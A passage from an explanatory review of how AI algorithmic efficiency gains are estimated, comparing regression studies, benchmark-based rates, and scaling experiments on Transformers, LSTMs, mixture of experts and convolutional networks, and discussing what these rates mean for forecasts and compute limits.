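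Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and note that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues later tested the figure experimentally. A more direct comparison in Ho and colleagues' appendix also gives a slower pace. The compute needed for models about as good as Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months, and for models about as good as ALiBi, a later model, it halved every 16.6 months.

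The Shapley values attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement between pairs of models to larger scale and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share was 32% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2018 Transformer, but only 7% between that Transformer and GPT-3. As with images, the smaller share need not mean that algorithms improved more slowly. The researchers' preferred explanation, quoted in MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, is that algorithms kept improving at a roughly constant rate while compute grew much faster.

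### The Transformer's share

Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of the Transformer by multiplying the loss in their formula by an extra factor for the 103 Transformers in their data. In the conference version, this factor lowered the loss by 5.4%. Loss falls very slowly with compute in the fitted formula, so achieving the same reduction without the Transformer would take 9.6 times as much compute, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. In the first version of the study, the estimate was 7.2 times.

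These figures are for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about the size of the largest at the time. At 10²² FLOPs, the conference version gives a compute-equivalent gain of 8.4. By either estimate, the gain from one architecture equaled nearly two years of progress at the average rate. The gain could be larger on long texts, which Transformers may handle better than recurrent networks, but the study did not control for text length.

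Ho and colleagues also tried to measure progress without the Transformers. The first version gave a similar halving time of 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time would mean the compute needed had grown. Too few models remained to tell whether other improvements had followed a steady trend.

### When better laboratories use more compute

Newer language models tend to have both better algorithms and more compute, which makes the two effects hard to separate. If every laboratory increased its compute at the same pace, a regression could not distinguish the effect of extra compute from that of a later release date. Compute growth varies enough between laboratories to allow an estimate, but the correlation between compute and date makes it less precise.

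Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a different problem, which is that the formula gives every model from the same date the same algorithmic efficiency, although some laboratories have better methods than others. If those laboratories also choose different amounts of compute or data, the estimate is biased, and adding more models of the same kind does not remove the bias.

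Suppose one laboratory uses ten times as much data as its rival and also has methods that make each token twice as useful. Its model performs as if it had 20 times as much data. The regression includes only the tenfold difference, so it overestimates the effect of data. It then attributes to growing datasets some of the improvement over the years that came from better algorithms.

The bias reverses if laboratories with better methods tend to use less data. A laboratory that leads because of its algorithms may see no need for a huge dataset, while a weaker rival may use one to catch up. The regression then underestimates the value of data and overestimates the pace of algorithmic progress.

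Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' study, with the true rate of progress set at 45% per year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between hidden algorithm quality and data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

One comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. The exponent β, which sets how fast loss falls with more data, is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the algorithm fixed but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' regression. The estimated pace of progress is the yearly coefficient divided by β, so Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that the study overstates progress about ninefold. If that correction applied to the whole result, the halving time would be six years instead of eight months.

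But the two exponents may differ for other reasons, as Whitfill acknowledges. The experimental formula includes a minimum loss that remains no matter how large the model is, but most of Ho and colleagues' variants omit it. Without this term, the fitted curve has to be flatter, which lowers the exponent. Ho and colleagues report that adding the term hardly changed their halving time, so the ninefold correction is probably too large.

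Anson Ho nevertheless calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of the earlier study in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). To address it, Whitfill suggests experiments that vary compute or algorithms separately, or data in which something unrelated to algorithm quality changed how much compute laboratories used.

### Estimates from many benchmarks

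Language models soon reach the top scores on most tests, so few tests cover many years of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty on a common scale. Their formula predicts a score of 50% when the two are equal, and a higher score the further capability exceeds difficulty.

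They then related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × ln(F) + b

The number k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, the researchers compared Meta's LLaMA models of different sizes within each of three generations. Models in one generation share a training recipe, so hidden differences between laboratories cannot distort the estimate in the way Whitfill describes.

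The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 per year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of about 6 per year, or e^(0.297 / 0.168). This result depends heavily on k, which comes from only 12 models. The first LLaMA generation alone gives a factor of 5, LLaMA 2 gives 4 and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Among the models with the best algorithms for their date, which were not always the most capable, the central estimate was 9.

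### Where the figure of 60 times per year comes from

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, states that estimates of yearly progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold. The lower figure is Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time expressed as a yearly factor. The higher figure comes from Scher's (2025) *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

Scher used an index that averages ten tests of language models. For each of several index scores, Scher listed the models that reached that score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that compute fell. The median result was a 16-fold fall per year. A weighted average of the results' logarithms gave 57-fold, which Scher rounded to 60.

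In most of the individual results, the compute needed to reach a given index score fell between 5-fold and 210-fold per year, but for a score of 45 it fell about 30,000-fold. Without that result, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The 45-point line starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less estimated compute, a difference too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

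The published rates differ partly because they measure different things:

| Estimate | Performance measure | Fall in compute per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Perplexity after initial training | 3× | 8 months |
| *Rosetta Stone*, most capable models | Combined test scores | 6× | 4.6 months |
| *Rosetta Stone*, best algorithms | Combined test scores | 9× | 3.8 months |
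| Scher, median | Index of ten tests | 16× | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Index of ten tests | 57× | 2 months |

The 3-fold figure covers only initial training on large amounts of text, but later training, for example in following instructions or reasoning step by step, also improves test scores. Reasoning models often use more inference compute to reach a higher score. Scher counted their best scores but not this extra compute, so part of the measured saving is a shift from training compute to inference compute. Newer models may also be better tuned to popular tests.

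Scher also measured how quickly developers can match an existing capability. Developers can do this by distilling a small model from a larger one, and the calculation leaves out the larger model's training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The rate of catching up therefore may not apply to developers trying to build the most capable model yet. The main analysis in *Rosetta Stone* excludes models known to have been distilled.

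Rates can also agree by coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates with halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months. The 8-month figure is for training compute, while the 7.5-month figure is based on the prices of running open models, so one does not confirm the other.

Anson Ho's best guess is that total progress in training, including data and later training, is 10-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Ho suspects that much of this comes from better data. The regressions cannot test this because they count cleaner or more relevant training text as an algorithmic improvement.

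### Why the regressions cannot show a steady trend

A regression with a single yearly rate produces a steady trend whatever the real history was. Suppose efficiency is flat for four years, then jumps 16-fold and stays there for another four. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of these eight yearly values gives a halving time of about 16 months, although all the progress came at once.

Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate a separate value for each year, but they had too few networks, most of them from later years. They chose a constant rate to keep the random error manageable, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant.

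Ho and colleagues made a partial test by allowing the rate of progress to change once, at the start of a year, and repeating the fit for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the break in each case, but the difference was large only for 2017, the year the Transformer appeared. They found no strong evidence of a lasting speedup, but note that a smaller one could easily go undetected in their data.

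They also tried formulas in which the benefit of extra compute or data changes over time. These explained 88 to 91% of the variation among the left-out models, compared with about 91% for the preferred formula. The data therefore fit a saving that is the same at every scale about as well as one that depends on scale. *Rosetta Stone* could not distinguish these possibilities either, because its formula uses the same k for all years.

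That study did look for a change in the growth of capability, which includes the effect of larger training runs. Its best-fitting break was in April 2024, when yearly growth among leading models rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. But the same method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data that had none.

### How forecasters use the rates

Forecasters often multiply growth in training compute by gains in efficiency, as Hernandez and Brown do. If training compute grows fourfold per year for four years, effective compute grows about 21,000-fold with a 3-fold yearly efficiency gain and 3.3 billion-fold with a 60-fold yearly gain.

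Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a tool for forecasting when AI might transform the economy, starts from Erdil and Besiroglu's result for image classification. It uses a yearly gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude, or about 2.5-fold, with an 80% interval of 1.8-fold to 6-fold. Users can adjust the rate in case progress towards transformative AI is faster or slower than in image classification.

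*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several possible paths to 2030. Progress could slow because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Efficiency affects each path. If training compute grows more slowly, more of the progress has to come from better algorithms, and if AI systems speed up research, efficiency may rise faster. The report also finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, which a forecast based on the 3-fold rate would leave out.

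Barnett applies the rates to a proposed international ban on training runs above a set amount of compute. As efficiency improves, developers could train a dangerous model with less compute, so governments would have to keep lowering the limit. The compute needed would fall 100-fold in about four years at a rate of 3-fold per year, but in only 13 or 14 months at 60-fold. The catch-up rate applies here because the limit has to stop others from reproducing a known capability. That rate may overstate the danger if the ban also prevents anyone from training the larger models that make distillation possible.

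In Tadepalli's model of AI systems improving AI research, progress can accelerate without more hardware or researchers only if efficiency grows faster than research effort has grown. The central estimates, in logarithmic growth per year, are 0.92 for efficiency and 0.86 for research effort. Their ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. Knowing the efficiency rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether this acceleration occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

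## Ablation and scaling experiments: many small gains or a few large ones

The main regressions assume that a year of better methods reduces the compute needed by the same factor in small and large training runs. Researchers can test this by training old and new designs at several sizes. Such experiments can also show whether progress came from many small improvements or a few large ones.

### Gain as a function of scale

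Gundlach and colleagues treat the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C) of the old method's compute. Its shape depends on how fast each method's error falls as compute grows. A language model's loss has a floor, the irreducible loss, because even a perfect model could not predict every word. Above that floor, the loss roughly follows a power law:

loss above the floor = A × C^−a

The number a is the scaling exponent. If the new method has the constant B and the exponent b, setting the two losses equal gives

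f(C) = (A / B)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

With equal exponents, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute. In this invented example, one new method has the same exponent as the old method, and another has an exponent twice as large:

| Old method's compute | Compute needed, equal exponents | Gain | Compute needed, doubled exponent | Gain |
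|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The methods are the same in every row. The second method's gain rises from 10 to 1,000 only because the training runs get larger.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the first case gives two parallel lines and the second gives lines that move apart.

### Small improvements to the Transformer

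Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much compute each model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. They chose this target because it was the lowest loss that every version reached. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so these are very weak models. For comparison, the target perplexity in the NanoGPT speedrun is about 27.

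| Newer choice | Older or alternative choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each step | Normalising them after each step | 1.87 |
| AdamW, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each parameter | SGD, which uses one step size for all | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU as the non-linear function | GELU | 1.17 |
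| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | The original Transformer's schedule | under 1.05 |

Multiplying the gains from separate ablations overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer" with an older non-linear function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the gains from the separate ablations predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The same method predicts a gain of 21.7 times from an older recurrent network to the modern Transformer, compared with a measured gain of 7.9. Nearly all of this difference comes from the same four changes, since replacing 3.55 with 1.33 reduces 21.7 to about 8.

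Multiplying the gains from separate ablations overstates the total gain when components depend on one another. Suppose a design needs 6 units of compute with two new components, 10 with only one of them and 12 with neither. Removing each component separately suggests two gains of 1.67, which multiply to 2.8, but the two together reduce compute only by a factor of 2. Gundlach and colleagues compare such ablations to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in a Model T. Multiplying understates the total gain when two components solve the same problem, because removing one has little effect as long as the other remains.

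The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The measured gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Individual training runs give gains of 2.7 and 5.9, which are also below the predictions.

### The Transformer's growing lead over the LSTM

The recurrent network in this comparison was an LSTM (long short-term memory), the standard design for language before the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design, subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

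| Design | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

For the modern Transformer and the LSTM, 1 − a/b is 0.28. Each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute therefore multiplies the Transformer's gain by 10^0.28, or 1.9. The gain is 7.9 at a loss of 5.3 and 29 at a loss of 4.4.

The second figure already seems to involve some extrapolation. By the fitted curve, an LSTM needs almost 10¹⁸ FLOPs to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM in the experiment used roughly 10¹⁷, if training takes about 6 FLOPs per parameter per token.

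The two Transformers have nearly equal exponents (0.093 and 0.089), so Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from the four later changes as constant. But if those exponents held from 10¹⁶ to 10²² FLOPs, the gain would become about 1.8 times as large. They also found little difference in exponent between AdamW and SGD, though training with SGD was less stable.

They calculated a second scale-dependent gain, from how compute is divided between a larger model and more training text, without training any models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, a rule named after their model, Chinchilla.

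For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Following the Chinchilla formula, a run can match the Kaplan model's loss with 3.7 times less compute, without any change to the architecture. Around 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the two rules perform almost equally well.

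### Extrapolating to the models of 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for the training compute of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and the small later changes | 2.6 | 12% |
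| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the gains multiply. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total. An earlier version of the study gave a total of 6,930. Gundlach and colleagues also give this figure in their conference abstract, and later writers still quote it.

The total gain is far lower at small scales. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOPs, it could be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would give over ten years. A laboratory with little compute would therefore have gained much less from the same inventions than a large one.

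The total of 3,360 is within a factor of about 6.5 of the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues derived from their 2024 regression. This is weak confirmation, because the regression's uncertainty range runs from a few dozen to more than 100,000. The estimates for the Transformer also differ, with the regression putting its gain at about 10 for runs of 10²⁵ FLOPs and the experiments implying 77 at the much smaller scale of 2017.

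### The rate of progress depends on the reference model

If a gain grows with compute, the measured rate of progress depends on which old model researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that share the same design, while training compute grows 4.1-fold each year, the historical trend for notable models. They assume that these models are always twice as efficient as dense Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

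The following table uses an invented starting gain of 100 over the LSTM and their growth rate of about 63% per year:

| Year | Compute used | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain over the LSTM | Gain over a dense Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 668 | 163 | 2 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 4,470 | 266 | 2 |

Efficiency improves by 63% per year when measured against LSTMs and by 0% when measured against dense Transformers. Both figures are correct, and nobody invents anything during the period. A steady exponential trend can therefore come from a single old invention and steadily growing budgets.

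This matters for forecasts that multiply growth in compute by a separate yearly gain in efficiency. If most of the efficiency gain depends on larger training runs, it will shrink when those runs stop growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) gives this as an argument that a legal limit on training compute would hold back AI progress more than the usual 3-fold yearly rate suggests. Researchers working under such a limit would need to worry less about efficiency gains that appear only in larger runs.

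*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have developed methods that favour large runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they might look for methods that make better use of small runs, as some academic laboratories already do. Past experience would then lead us to underestimate how much progress is possible without more compute.

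### How far the evidence reaches

The greatest weakness is how far the conclusion extrapolates from the experiments. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who calls the extrapolation heroic, points out that the models cover only small amounts of compute and that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. The difference in exponents might change with scale. Gundlach told Ho that the project had little compute available.

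Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents. Changing this difference by 25% in either direction, while holding the loss measured at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. Without holding that loss fixed, the totals range from 17 to 2.16 million. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in all these cases, but the total is little more than a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

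The models were also unusually small. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million parameters, but about 19 million of them were in its embedding table, which holds 384 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens. Its recurrent layer had only about 1 million. Gundlach and colleagues used a single recurrent layer because two layers did worse at every size they tried. They acknowledge that researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and that a similar effort might improve the LSTM's exponent.

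Earlier research is divided on whether architecture affects scaling exponents. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study of speech models in which Droppo and Elibol also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists evidence on both sides. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found different exponents for models of forces between atoms, depending on whether the network had physical symmetries built in. A 2022 study of translation found that the exponent for data stayed mostly the same when researchers changed the architecture.

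The experiments also omit some possible sources of progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets or study training after the initial stage. Ho notes that models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* adds another possible source, methods that let models handle longer texts. Its rough guess is that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer itself, amount to less than a factor of 10, or about 30% per year.

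Gundlach has acknowledged two further problems in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The researchers chose improvements that had proved important, which favours those that work well at large scale. The experiments also imply a gain of only 2.85 for 2019 to 2023, while the average rate in the NanoGPT speedrun implies 6.77. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations, but also that some speedrun tricks work only in small models.

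The study may underestimate progress from mixture of experts. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it and assumed a constant twofold gain, based on earlier comparisons. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) gives a formula in which the gain over dense models grows with compute. It predicts a more than sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOPs for a model that activates about 3% of its experts for each token. Although fitted to gains below sixfold, the formula also predicted the larger gains in the paper's experiments. Forethought cites this result and another study's estimate of a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOPs.

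Replacing 2 with 7 would raise the total from 3,360 to about 11,800 and the scale-dependent share from 88% to 97%. This is only an illustration, since models in 2023 did not necessarily use such efficient designs. A growing gain from mixture of experts would also change the reference example, where progress measured against dense Transformers would no longer be 0%, even if the design stayed the same.

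Some gains may shrink with scale instead. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering the training data helped when compute was low but did harm when compute was high enough. Researchers who experimented only on small models would then favor a method that makes large models worse.

### Depthwise convolutions at larger scales

Making a wide network even wider hardly changes the share of operations that depthwise separable layers save. The compute-equivalent gain would also be constant if the layers' effect on accuracy did not change with scale, but we cannot tell from the operation count whether it does.

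A wider network can carry similar information in several channels and filter each one differently, which would make the layer's restriction less harmful. But a network with more data and training might learn more from the extra filters in a standard convolution, and the restriction would then do more harm.

The evidence from image networks is mixed. The estimated gain from swapping in depthwise separable convolutions was smaller in ResNet-200 than in ResNet-50. But Xception's lead over Inception V3 was larger on the huge JFT dataset than on ImageNet, though Chollet used a different score for each dataset.

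*Primer* (So et al., 2021), a more systematic study, used an automated search over about 25,000 candidate programs to find a more efficient Transformer language model. Two changes produced most of the improvement: squaring the ReLU output in the feed-forward step, and applying a depthwise convolution of width 3 to the queries, keys and values. Wider depthwise convolutions and standard convolutions did not help, and sometimes made the model worse.

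So and colleagues compared Primer with ordinary Transformers at sizes from 23 to 385 million parameters. When they chose the best model size for each amount of compute, the curves were roughly parallel, so Primer's gain was about constant. When they kept the model size fixed and trained for longer, the gain grew. A fixed-size model improves more slowly as training continues, so the older design needs much more compute for its last small improvements.

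Their results for models with 537 million parameters show how much this matters. T5 is a Transformer from Google, and T5++ is a version with several later improvements:

| Comparison | Target perplexity | Older design (chip-hours) | Primer (chip-hours) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With T5 | 13.25 | 15,700 | 3,800 | about 4.2 |
| With T5++ | 13.25 | 4,600 | 3,800 | 1.2 |
| With T5++ | 12.69 | 16,500 | 8,300 | 2.0 |

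Primer's gain over T5++ rises from 1.2 to 2.0 when the target becomes slightly harder. Its gain over the original T5 is much larger, but most of that comes from improvements already in T5++. So and colleagues warn that researchers can inflate such a gain by training the baseline for longer than necessary. They copied T5's published training setup to avoid choosing a favourable length themselves.

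The experiment does not separate the convolution's scaling from that of the squared ReLU, the more effective of the two changes. It also adds a convolution instead of replacing a standard one with one that needs less compute. A constant gain for Primer therefore does not show that the gain from replacing standard convolutions is constant.

### Convolutional language models against Transformers

A replacement for self-attention can look competitive in small models but fall behind in larger ones. For *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten architectures at several sizes on the same web text for the same number of steps. One architecture used the lightweight depthwise convolutions that Wu and colleagues had tested in translation.

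The table gives operations in the study's own units and the loss, where lower is better. The last column estimates how many times more compute the convolutional model needs than a Transformer with the same loss, by interpolating between the Transformer's sizes:

| Size | Transformer operations | Transformer loss | Convolution operations | Convolution loss | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
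| Small | 3.7 | 2.02 | 3.8 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Base | 11.4 | 1.75 | 10.6 | 1.95 | 2.1 |
| Large | 34.3 | 1.61 | 41.0 | 1.76 | 3.8 |
| XL | 63.8 | 1.49 | 77.0 | 1.75 | 6.8 |

This gain depends on scale, like the one in the LSTM experiments. At an even smaller size, the two designs had almost equal losses of 2.47 and 2.50. A researcher who tested only that size might have concluded that convolutions could replace self-attention with little loss of performance. Dynamic convolutions, which had matched self-attention in the translation experiments, also fell behind in larger models.

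The gap was wider on language-understanding tests such as SuperGLUE. Between the Large and XL sizes, the Transformer's average SuperGLUE score rose from 78.3 to 81.5, while the convolutional model's fell from 65.6 to 64.1. Tay and colleagues suggest that convolutions are poorly suited to tasks that require comparing two pieces of text in the same input.

Their training setup may exaggerate the difference in scaling. They enlarged the models using the Transformer's usual proportions and trained every size for the same number of steps. Better proportions or training settings might have helped the convolutional models. They give a similar warning about their largest mixture-of-experts model, which they scaled poorly. Its weak result is therefore little evidence against the growing gains reported for newer designs.

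Combining convolutions with attention appears to work better than using convolutions alone. In *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, comparing Transformers, the recurrent model Mamba, the convolutional model Hyena and hybrids of these designs. A small function generates the values of Hyena's filters, so the filters can cover a whole text without needing more parameters. The best hybrids reduced perplexity by up to 20% at equal compute.

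Poli and colleagues also looked for a way to identify good designs before training large models. They trained small models on artificial tasks, such as recalling a value from earlier in the input or copying selected tokens. This training takes only minutes, and the scores correlated with the perplexity of much larger models, especially within one family of designs.

This might help with a problem that Gundlach and colleagues raise, that a method with a large benefit at scale may look unimpressive in a small experiment. But a test that ranks designs correctly at one amount of compute may not predict their scaling exponents, and the ranking can reverse at a larger scale, as Tay and colleagues' experiments with lightweight convolutions show.

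### Large convolutional networks for images

For images, the Transformer's advantage depends strongly on which convolutional network researchers compare it with. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision Transformer (ViT), reports that ViTs needed 2 to 4 times less training compute than ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five datasets. Hybrids that process an image with a ResNet before passing it to a Transformer performed slightly better than ViTs when trained with little compute, but this advantage disappeared in larger models.

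Later hybrids of convolution and attention did well at larger scales. One version of the network described in *CoAtNet* (2021) nearly matched the accuracy of NFNet-F4+, a large convolutional network, with half the training time and half the parameters. A larger version, trained with about the same resources as NFNet-F4+, reached 89.77% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 89.2%.

Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, argued that many comparisons had used weak convolutional baselines, often the original ResNet. They trained NFNets of several sizes on about 4 billion labelled images, using between 400 and 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips. The loss followed a straight line on logarithmic axes, as it does for Transformers. After further training on ImageNet, their largest network was about as accurate as ViTs with similar training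 budgets:

| Network | Type | TPU-v4 core-hours | ImageNet top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

A change to the final training stage raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The 2- to 4-fold advantage of the early ViTs disappears against this stronger baseline. However, the networks did not train on exactly the same images, and Smith and colleagues took the Transformers' accuracy from earlier papers.

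Core-hours also depend on how well a network suits the chip, and NFNet's designers had optimised it for the TPU-v4. On that chip, NFNet-F7+ takes slightly fewer core-hours to train than ViT-g/14. On the older TPU-v3, Smith and colleagues estimate that it would take more, about 250,000 (their paper prints "250", evidently in thousands) compared with 210,000 for ViT-g/14.
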